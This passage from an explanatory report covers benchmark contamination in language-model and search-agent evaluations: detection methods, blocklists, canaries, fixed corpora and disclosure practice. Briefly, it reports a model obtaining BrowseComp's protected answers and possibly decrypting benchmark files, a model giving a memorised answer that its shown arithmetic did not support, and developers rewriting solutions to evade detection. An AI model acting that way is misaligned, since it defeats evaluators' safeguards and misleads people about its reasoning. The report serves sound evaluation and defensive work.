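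The researchers trace most of this effect to clipping, a common rule that limits how far one training step can change the model. With clipping, the model's confidence on the unseen questions caught up with its confidence on the leaked ones, which closed the gap that the tests depend on. Without clipping, the simple test's AUC dropped by only about 0.02, to 0.73.

The score remained inflated after much of the evidence of contamination had disappeared. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* puts the remaining inflation at 7.1 points, but that figure compares the contaminated model after reinforcement learning with a clean model that had not had any. When both had clean reinforcement learning, the contaminated model averaged 45.6% and the clean one 40.5%. That difference of about five points is the fairer estimate, down from 8.8 points before reinforcement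 learning.

The same paper cites 2024 work by Dekoninck and colleagues, who evaded detection by having a strong model rewrite a benchmark's solutions before training on them. That took deliberate effort, but a developer who accidentally trained on leaked questions may remove much of the evidence just by moving on to reinforcement learning, the usual next step.

Questions can also leak into reinforcement learning. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) created such leaks on purpose, using two years of AIME questions and two sets of logic puzzles. The older tests had little to detect because the training rewards answers and doesn't raise the probability of any particular text. One of them, Min-K%, averaged an AUC of 0.49 on one model and 0.42 on another.

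The paper's own test, Self-Critique, asks the model to solve a problem, then solve it again in a different way, and compares the model's uncertainty at each token in the two attempts. If the patterns are very similar, the model may have learned a single rewarded approach during training. This test raised the average AUC to 0.70 and 0.64, which is better than guessing but far too low to establish contamination from a single question. The individual results are also imprecise because an AIME year has only 30 questions.

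It isn't clear that leaks during reinforcement learning matter much. In the Qwen experiment, a model exposed to the benchmark questions only during a short round of reinforcement learning averaged 39.7%, slightly below the clean model's 40.5%. Longer training could have a different effect. Both studies also used mathematics, science and logic questions, which depend on reasoning, whereas a search agent would be rewarded in training for finding facts.

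### Newly written parallel tests

A parallel test skips the question of exposure and measures inflation directly. Somebody writes new questions that are as hard as the published ones, and the same model takes both tests:

gap = score on the published test − score on the new test

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) created GSM1k, a new test modelled on GSM8K. People wrote its 1,205 questions without help from language models. Each writer received three GSM8K problems as examples and a number of solution steps to aim for. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team dropped any problem where the answers differed. They then removed questions until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

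A gap between GSM8K and GSM1k scores is meaningful only if the two tests are equally hard, so Zhang and colleagues checked this in three ways. They showed people four GSM8K questions and one GSM1k question, and people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems on average. Two older models, trained on data from before GSM8K existed, scored about the same on both tests.

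Several models did worse on the new questions, by up to 8 points, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every model size. The leading models of 2024 showed little or no gap. For a model that scores 80% on tests of this size, chance alone moves the gap by about 1.6 points in either direction, so a 2-point gap could be chance, while an 8-point gap is clear evidence of a real drop.

The gap can have causes other than leaked questions. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability that each model assigned to GSM8K's questions, as a rough sign of exposure, and found a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the gap. One model with a large gap assigned GSM8K a fairly low probability. It may have learned from a reward model (a program that scores answers during training) that had learned GSM8K's solutions. Developers can also produce a gap by training on problems in the same style, or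 by choosing the version of a model that does best on the benchmark.

Models that saw benchmark questions in training don't always score higher on them than on comparable new ones. The developers of the Llemma models published their training data and reported that it contained a few GSM8K questions, yet the models did about as well on GSM1k. A model that can already solve such problems gains little from having seen some of them. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is why Mistral Large is the only Mistral model without a gap between its two scores, since the company is unlikely to have removed the questions from the training data of just one model.

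Parallel tests work on closed models because they need only the models' answers, but they become less reliable as their questions get out. Zhang and colleagues had to send their questions to the companies whose models they tested, and held a few back in case the rest leaked. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, so a model trained after that may have had both the original and parallel tests in its training data.

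New web questions are much harder to match to the originals in difficulty than new arithmetic problems are. The writer has to match the number of steps, how obscure the facts are, how many pages report them and how well search engines cover those pages. This makes the drop in scores from BrowseComp to LiveBrowseComp hard to interpret. Small benchmarks also limit what a comparison can detect. If GAIA had a parallel version with 466 questions, chance would move the gap between the two scores by about 3 points for an agent that scores 60%, which would hide an inflation of one or two points.

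### Evidence in search logs

A search log can prove exposure much more directly because it records the pages the agent retrieved. Nobody can read thousands of logs in full, so investigators use automatic detectors.

The quickest check is the address-matching program that Han and colleagues used. Wang and colleagues point out in their study of medical benchmarks that a dataset's page may keep the questions and answers in separate places, so a matching address doesn't prove that the agent retrieved the answer.

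Text matching searches a page for the question's wording. If a question has 200 characters and a forum post repeats 170 of them without a break, the match is 0.85 on Wang and colleagues' measure, and the question is almost certainly on the page, though the answer may not be. Changing a word in the middle of the question could roughly halve the match, and translating the question would reduce it to almost nothing.

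An LLM judge can also check for the answer. The judge in Wang and colleagues' study rarely raises false alarms because it counts only pages that copy the question's wording. But it can miss a blog post that gives away the answer while explaining the question in different words.

Two numbers describe such a detector. Precision is the share of its flags that are real leaks, and recall is the share of real leaks that it flags. Together they give an estimate of the true number:

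real leaks = flagged × precision / recall

If a detector flags 84 questions with 100% precision and 83.3% recall, the estimated number of leaked questions is 84 × 1 / 0.833, or about 101. The detector would have missed about 17 of them.

The result in this example is not an estimate for HLE because its numbers come from different detectors. Han and colleagues' program flagged 84 HLE questions for one agent, while 83.3% is the LLM judge's recall on 160 questions from Medbullets.

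Even for Medbullets, the recall is very uncertain. The judge flagged only ten turns in the whole benchmark, so a recall of 83.3% must mean that it caught either 5 of 6 leaks or 10 of 12. Catching 10 of 12 is consistent with a true recall of about 52% to 98%. In the example, 84 flags would then correspond to between 86 and 163 real leaks.

A precise recall figure still wouldn't carry over to another benchmark, because recall depends on the kinds of leak present. Medbullets questions are long descriptions of patients, which revision sites tend to copy word for word. A detector that catches 95% of exact copies and 20% of reworded ones would have a recall of 84% if 85% of the leaks were exact copies, but only 58% if half were. To measure recall on each benchmark, somebody would have to read a sample of its logs, including logs that the detector didn't flag. For MedQA, Wang and colleagues checked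 only the flagged cases, so they could calculate precision but not recall.

### Comparing flagged questions with the rest

Once a detector has flagged some questions, the obvious next step is to compare the agent's accuracy on those questions with its accuracy on the others. The trouble is that the two groups may differ in difficulty. Let *F* be the accuracy on flagged questions, *B* the accuracy on the same questions with the leaks blocked, and *U* the accuracy on unflagged questions. Then:

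F − U = (F − B) + (B − U)

The gap between an agent's accuracy on flagged and unflagged questions combines the effect of the leaks with any difference in difficulty, and the flagged questions may be harder or easier. Suppose an agent gets 70% of flagged questions and 60% of unflagged questions right, a gap of 10 points. If it gets 55% of the flagged questions right with the leaks blocked, the leaks added 15 points. If the flagged questions are easier and it gets 68% of them right with the leaks blocked, the leaks added only 2 points.

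Flagged questions may be harder or easier than the rest. Agents search longer on hard questions and so have more chances to find a leak, which would make flagged questions harder. But people may post more about questions on popular subjects, which are often easier. Wang and colleagues say they assume the two groups are equally difficult, but their strange results for address matches suggest otherwise. In Han and colleagues' GPQA test, the flagged questions were harder, which completely hid one agent's benefit from the leaks until the blocked re-run.

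### Re-running with the leak blocked

A re-run measures F − B directly because it removes only the leak and keeps the questions the same. It is the strongest check for search-time contamination, but it can fail in several ways.

Agents don't give the same answer every time. If an agent solves a question without using a leak in 80% of attempts, and the tester re-runs ten questions it answered correctly the first time, about two will fail even if the leaks made no difference. A tester who re-runs only the correctly answered questions will overstate the effect of the leaks. It is better to re-run all flagged questions several times, with and without the block.

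The block may also be too narrow. Removing Hugging Face still leaves any copies of the question in papers or on forums, so an agent may find one and score as well as before. The tester would then underestimate the effect of leaks in general.

Blocking a site can remove too much as well. Hugging Face also hosts documentation for thousands of AI models, and a question about one of those models may depend on it. An agent that fails after the site is blocked may have lost its best legitimate source. Date filters remove even more legitimate material, which is why the effect of Han and colleagues' date cutoff was hard to interpret.

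Applying the same block to the unflagged questions partly addresses this. If accuracy falls by 15 points on flagged questions and by 2 on the others, the leaks probably account for about 13 of the 15 points. This estimate assumes that the blocked site's pages without leaked answers are equally useful for both groups, which may be false if the flagged questions are the ones about AI models. Removing only the pages that contain the leaked answer avoids most of this problem, but it requires finding all of them first.

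### What a clean result rules out

A single log entry that shows a page with the question and its answer proves that the agent was exposed to the answer, even if the detector missed other leaks. How much a clean result establishes depends on which leaks the detector can recognise and how much material it examined.

Wang and colleagues found no leaked answers for Valyu's agent in 100 MedQA questions. If the true leak rate were 3%, a perfect check would still have a 5% chance of finding none in a sample of that size, so the result can't rule out a rate of about 3%. If the check caught only half of all leaks, the upper limit would be about 6%. If it couldn't recognise reworded questions at all, the result would set no limit on how often those leaked.

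Clean results from checks of training data have the same weakness. The permutation test gave a p-value of 0.59 for Llama 2 on GSM8K, which is not evidence of contamination. According to Oren and colleagues, results like this make it unlikely that a model saw most of the test sets more than two to ten times. The model could still have seen a single copy, paraphrased questions or the sources behind the questions.

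Outsiders can check less of what a closed agent does. Wang and colleagues could establish from Gemini Deep Research's list of visited pages that the agent had opened many pages with leaked answers, but not what it did with them. The list also wouldn't show a leaked answer that appeared in a search result the agent never opened.

Outsiders often can't run the stronger experiment either. Han and colleagues ran their blocking tests on Perplexity's agents because the public interfaces of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered too few search filters. Outsiders can still give a closed agent a parallel test, because that requires only its answers. But if the agent does worse on the new questions, the gap alone doesn't show whether it had memorised the old answers, found them online or had more practice with that style of question.

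## Protecting questions after they are published

Preventing contamination is easier than measuring it afterwards, but prevention conflicts with the reasons for publishing a benchmark. Other researchers need the questions to run the test, and the answers both to grade it and to find its mistakes. Any copy they receive can end up in training data or search results.

### Canary strings

A canary string is a long, unique marker that a benchmark's creators put in its files. Developers can search their training data for the string and drop every document that contains it. If a finished model can reproduce the string, it has probably trained on a document that contains it. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) gives the example of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks that each contain a canary string.

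Canary strings keep a benchmark out of training data only if developers filter for them. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reports that it filtered its training data for two widely used canaries, one from BIG-bench and one from the Alignment Research Center. Other benchmarks reuse these strings, so a model that can recite one hasn't necessarily seen any particular benchmark.

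Anthropic also used two text filters. One removed documents containing at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark, and the other removed documents in which more than 40% of the 20-token sequences overlapped with a benchmark. Staff then searched the data by hand. They found little contamination for many benchmarks, including HLE, but reworded AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers had passed through the filters.

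In one transcript, the model worked out the fraction 27,903/32,768, added the numerator and denominator as the question required, and wrote that the sum was 237. The sum is 60,671, but 237 is the correct answer to the problem, so the model had probably memorised it.

A canary couldn't have prevented this, because AIME is a school competition and people share its problems without any marker. Somebody might also quote a single BrowseComp question in a blog post without the canary, and one question is too few to meet Anthropic's five-pair rule. Anybody who wants to hide a copy can delete the canary.

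Anthropic suggests that people who publish models' responses to a benchmark add canaries to those responses too. This takes almost no effort and would also mark published logs of agent runs.

Canaries don't normally affect live search, because search engines and page readers ignore them. A tester could program the page reader to refuse any page that contains the canary string, but it would still open partial copies that leave the string out.

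### Gated and encrypted files

People can download a gated dataset only after they log in and accept some conditions. This keeps crawlers out, but it relies on everyone with access not to repost the file. If 1,000 people download a file and each has a one in 1,000 chance of posting an open copy, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Han and colleagues note that this can happen by accident. A researcher might add model outputs to the file and upload the result without the gate. The open copies of HLE that Perplexity's agents found had come from users of the gated original.

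Encryption also stops crawlers from collecting readable questions. But anyone running the test needs the key, so the creators of a public benchmark must also release the key. The questions then appear unencrypted in testers' logs and papers. An agent that can run code may also be able to find the key and decrypt the file. Claude Opus 4.6 obtained BrowseComp's protected answers in two cases.

Both measures are still worth using because they take little effort and prevent the most careless leaks. They delay contamination by an unpredictable amount of time.

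When an open copy appears, the benchmark's creators can ask the website to take it down. If the site agrees, agents can no longer open that copy, though a search engine may keep showing an extract for a while. A takedown can't remove the text from training data that a developer has already collected. It also works only for copies that somebody has noticed, so the creators have to keep looking for new ones.

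### Answers kept back

GAIA published the answers to its validation questions but withheld the answers to 300 others. To get a score on those 300, a team submits its agent's answers to a leaderboard, which grades them. The official answers aren't online, so nobody can copy them.

The questions are public, however, so people can work out the answers themselves. GAIA's annotators needed about seven minutes for a Level 1 question, and one person could probably answer all 300 in a couple of weeks. Researchers can also leak correct answers by publishing the logs of successful agents.

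A leaderboard that reports exact scores also reveals some information about the answers. If a team changes one answer out of 300 and its score rises by a third of a percentage point, the new answer is right. Limiting the number of submissions slows this down.

Princeton's leaderboard, *GAIA Benchmark*, runs agents on the 165 public validation questions rather than those with withheld answers, and offers the record of each run for download. This presumably makes the results much easier to check, but the public answers have been online since 2023, and all the models on the leaderboard with a listed release date came out in 2025.

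Running the same agents on both parts of GAIA would show whether the public answers inflate scores, but the Princeton page gives no scores for the withheld part. The two parts should be about equally hard, judging by their mix of levels. The page's percentages imply that 53 of the 165 validation questions (32%) are Level 1, compared with 146 of 466 (31%) in GAIA as a whole.

Even so, a comparison would detect only large effects. For an agent that scores 65%, chance alone moves the gap between a 165-question test and a 300-question test by about 4.6 points in either direction. A gap of nine points or more would be good evidence of inflation, but a three-point gap could easily be due to chance.

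Withholding answers also hides mistakes. The *GAIA-Verified* audit found defects in 27 of the 165 validation questions. If the 300 questions with withheld answers have the same defect rate, about 49 of them are faulty. Outsiders can't check the answer key, so a team can't tell when its agent loses a point for a correct answer.

### Blocked sites and date limits

A blocklist prevents an agent from opening certain pages during the test. Anthropic published the one it used when testing Claude Opus 4.6 on HLE. It blocks any web address that contains one of 27 patterns, ignoring slashes and capitalization. The list applies to both the search tool and the page reader, which matters because a search result can reveal an answer before the agent opens the page.

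Some patterns block whole sites, including Hugging Face, Scale AI's website and several sites where students share notes. Others block a single page, such as the HLE paper on arXiv, a post on X or a discussion on Hacker News. These single-page entries suggest that Anthropic blocked leaks one at a time as it found them.

A blocklist built this way will always lag behind new leaks. Anthropic's improved check found three more HLE answers that had relied on leaks, even though the blocklist was already in use. Matching addresses is also imprecise. A copy of the HLE paper on an unlisted site would not be blocked, while the pattern "hf.co", meant for Hugging Face's short address, also blocks any site whose name ends in "hf.com".

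Alternatively, a date filter can limit the agent to pages published before the benchmark's release. It can exclude leaks that nobody has discovered, but the filter that Han and colleagues used may have let undated pages through and removed legitimate sources published later.

Neither method keeps answers stable, because the agent normally gets a page's current text.

### BrowseComp-Plus

With a fixed corpus, the tester doesn't have to keep leaks out of a changing web. BrowseComp-Plus is the main example of this design. Chen and colleagues built it from BrowseComp's 1,266 questions in four steps:

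1. They gave each question and its answer to OpenAI's o3 model and asked it to find web pages that supported each clue. It failed for 124 questions. For another 137, the researchers couldn't download at least one of the pages, which left 1,005.
2. Fourteen university students checked the evidence. They had to mark the passage that supported each clue and decide whether a person could answer the whole question from the documents. If something was missing, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. This left 830 questions.
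3. To find distracting documents, or hard negatives, GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler searches. The researchers ran these on Google and downloaded up to 100 results for each.
4. They removed duplicates, which left 100,195 documents.

On average, a question has about six documents with evidence, three of which contain the answer, and 76 distractors. A document can count as containing the answer without stating it. For example, if the answer is the number of papers somebody has published, a list of the papers counts.

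The students spent over 400 hours on the work, or roughly half an hour for each question kept. In a spot check, their labels agreed more than 80% of the time.

To test whether the evidence was complete, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents for each question. It answered 93.5% correctly, and people who reviewed the rest concluded that the documents did contain what was needed. Qwen3-32B scored 83% in the same test, but only 10% when it had to search for the documents itself.

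This shows that the documents lead to the reference answer, but not that it is the only correct one. *FineVerify* later found errors in 10 of 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions.

### What a fixed corpus solves

Because the documents are frozen, agents can still find the saved copy of a page after its site deletes it, and two labs can run the same test years apart. Answers leaked online later don't enter the corpus. The Google results could have included a page that had already leaked an answer, but the maintainers can search the corpus for the questions' wording and remove such pages, and they only have to do this once.

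A fixed corpus also lets researchers measure how much the search tool contributes. Chen and colleagues tested agents with BM25, a standard method that matches keywords, and with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model that matches texts by meaning. They also asked the models to answer without search. The last column of the table uses the earlier formula, (S − k) / (1 − k), to estimate the share of unremembered answers that a model can find by searching.

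| Model | No search (%) | Search by keyword (%) | Search by meaning (%) | Unremembered answers found, search by meaning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 60 |
| o3 | 19.5 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 55 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 3.1 | 28.7 | 42.9 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | 35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 19.0 | 28.7 | 23 |

Changing only the search method raised GPT-5's score by 14 points and more than doubled Claude Opus 4's. If two labs tested agents on the live web with different search engines, a gap like this would look like a difference between the agents.

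### What a fixed corpus leaves unsolved

Freezing the documents does not stop models from answering from memory. GPT-5 answered about a quarter of the questions without opening a document. It leads gpt-oss-120B by 27 points with the better search method, but by only about 19 points on questions whose answers the models haven't memorised. Memory may therefore account for almost a third of the gap.

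Chen and colleagues suggest that o3 and GPT-5 may have been trained on BrowseComp. o3 is unlikely to have learned the questions from public copies, because it came out in April 2025, the same month as BrowseComp. Broad knowledge could also explain their results. The selection of questions may also have helped o3, because the researchers kept only those for which o3 had found usable evidence or people had filled the gaps.

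Publishing the corpus may even increase contamination, since developers can now train on documents they know contain the answers. KARL's developers, for example, used some of the documents to generate training questions.

Agents also no longer have to deal with the live web's blocked pages, interactive sites and PDFs, and they search a tiny collection. Yang and colleagues, who developed the Superintelligent Retrieval Agent, object that real agents have to pick the right page out of millions of plausible ones. Their alternative, BrowseComp-Wikipedia, has more than 25 million documents but only 232 questions.

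Chen and colleagues added almost 9.7 million general web documents to their corpus. With search by meaning, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1%, and that of Search-R1, an agent trained for search, fell from 10.4% to 8.3%. The researchers conclude that the small corpus is adequate because the larger one didn't change the overall pattern of results. But both agents are weak, so we can't infer much from their scores about how much harder a realistic corpus would be for GPT-5.

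GPT-5 scored 59.9% with live Google search, between its two scores on the fixed corpus. A BrowseComp-Plus score can therefore be higher or lower than a live score, depending on the search method.

BrowseComp-Plus also omits about a third of BrowseComp's questions, including those that depend on Google Maps and 13 with ambiguous answers. For many of the other omitted questions, neither o3 nor the students could assemble the evidence, so the remaining questions are probably easier than the average BrowseComp question.

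### Private test sets

The organisers of a private test keep both the questions and the answers secret. The ARC Prize Foundation tests models on private puzzles from ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which a model has to work out a rule from a few examples, and reports the results. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.0% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 69.2% on the second. The company had trained the model on the public puzzles from the first version but not on any from the second.

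Keeping the questions secret prevents both kinds of contamination, but every test of a closed model puts that secrecy at risk. The organisers have to send the questions to the company that runs the model and trust it not to keep them. In a web benchmark, the agent also sends parts of each question to a search engine, and some websites turn search queries into public pages, so the benchmark becomes less private each time somebody uses it.

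The greater drawback of a private test is that only its owners can check it for errors. Independent researchers found the errors in HLE, SimpleQA and GAIA because they could read both the questions and the answers. A private test probably has similar errors.

Outsiders can't check the questions in a private benchmark, which is a particular concern when the benchmark's owner also developed the model being tested. Anthropic tested its Claude Opus 4.5 on an internal benchmark of hard search questions, where the model scored 74.8% alone and 87.0% when it directed a team of smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. Readers can't tell how many of the questions have a second correct answer or an outdated answer, though the comparison may still be sound.

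An independent auditor could review a private test under a confidentiality agreement. The test's owners could also publish old questions after replacing them. Anyone could then check past results, but only after people had relied on them.

### Regularly renewed questions

Benchmark creators can also accept that questions will leak and replace them before the leaks matter. LiveBrowseComp and EvoBrowseComp use recent facts for this reason. New questions protect against memorisation as long as the models finished training before the facts appeared. They also protect briefly against leaks in live search, until people post copies.

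Fresh facts have their own disadvantages, because few pages report them at first and early reports are more likely to be corrected.

Renewing questions also takes a lot of work. At GAIA's estimate of two hours per question, replacing all 466 questions would take 932 hours, or almost six months for one person working full time. Keeping LiveBrowseComp's 335 questions within their 90-day window would require four new sets a year, or about 2,700 hours of work at the same rate. The actual total is probably higher because LiveBrowseComp's checks are much more thorough than GAIA's. Language models can reduce the work of writing questions, but people still need to check them.

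The new version may also be easier or harder than the old one. Even if both draw on the same kind of facts, an agent's scores on two sets of 400 questions will differ by chance, typically by about 3.5 points for an agent with a true accuracy of 60%. A new agent that scores three points above last year's record on this year's questions may therefore be no better than the agent that set the record.

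The best way to compare the difficulty of benchmark versions is to run several older agents on each new one. If they all score four points lower than they did on the previous version, the new questions are probably harder. Maintainers can also carry some questions over from one version to the next, as exam boards do, but those questions are the most likely to have leaked.

### How the protections compare

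| Protection | Changing answers | Training contamination | Search-time contamination | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary string | No effect | Removes copies that keep the string, if developers filter for it | Normally no effect | Almost none |
| Gated or encrypted file | No effect | Delays it until somebody posts an open copy | Delays it until somebody posts an open copy | Minor inconvenience |
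| Takedown requests | No effect | Only for data collected later | Removes known copies | Constant monitoring |
| Withheld answers | No effect, and outdated answers are harder to notice | Keeps out the official answers | Keeps out the official answers | Outsiders can't check the answers |
| Blocklist | No effect | No effect | Blocks known leaks | Loss of some honest sources |
| Date filter | Little effect | No effect | Blocks later pages with correct dates | Loss of newer honest sources |
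| Fixed corpus | Keeps the evidence the same | No effect | Excludes nearly all leaks | No test of the live web |
| Private test set | No effect | Prevents it while the questions stay secret | Prevents it while the questions stay secret | No outside scrutiny |
| Renewed questions | Removes outdated questions at each renewal | Prevents it for models trained earlier | Prevents it until copies appear | Annotation, and versions that are hard to compare |

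Combining a fixed corpus with new, unpublished questions would cover all three columns. GAIA's questions took two hours each, and checking the evidence for BrowseComp-Plus took half an hour per question. At those rates, 300 such questions would take about 750 hours. Measuring how agents cope with the live web would still require a separate test.

### What to disclose with a score

Han and colleagues recommend that developers report their measures against search-time contamination along with their scores. A useful report would include:

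- the dates of the run, since the web and the search engine may have changed since;
- the version of the benchmark, and any questions that the tester removed or corrected;
- the search engine, the other tools and the limits on their use;
- the grading method, including any instructions to an LLM judge;
- the full list of blocked sites and any date limit;
- how the tester looked for leaked answers, how many answers the check flagged, and how many of those people confirmed;
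- the scores before and after correction, and whether the tester ran the flagged questions again or marked them wrong;
- the model's score without search.

Seemingly minor details, such as document access and grading, can change a score more than most leaks do. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-4.1 scored 35.4% when it could read only the beginning of each document and 43.6% when it could open the whole text. When Anthropic regraded GPT-5's BrowseComp-Plus answers with its own instructions and a different judge, the score rose from 70.1% to 72.9%.

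Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 nearly meets these requirements. It gives the tools and token limits, the full HLE blocklist, and the BrowseComp scores before and after correction. Anthropic also discloses that it turned off the model's extended reasoning for BrowseComp because the model scored better without it. Disclosing this matters because picking the best of several settings on the test itself tends to raise the score. But Anthropic rechecked only the best single-agent setup for leaks, so its chart of scores at different token limits mixes corrected and uncorrected results.

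Publishing the full search logs, as Han and colleagues did, would let outsiders repeat the check for leaks. Testers should encrypt the logs and add a canary string so that the logs don't leak answers too.
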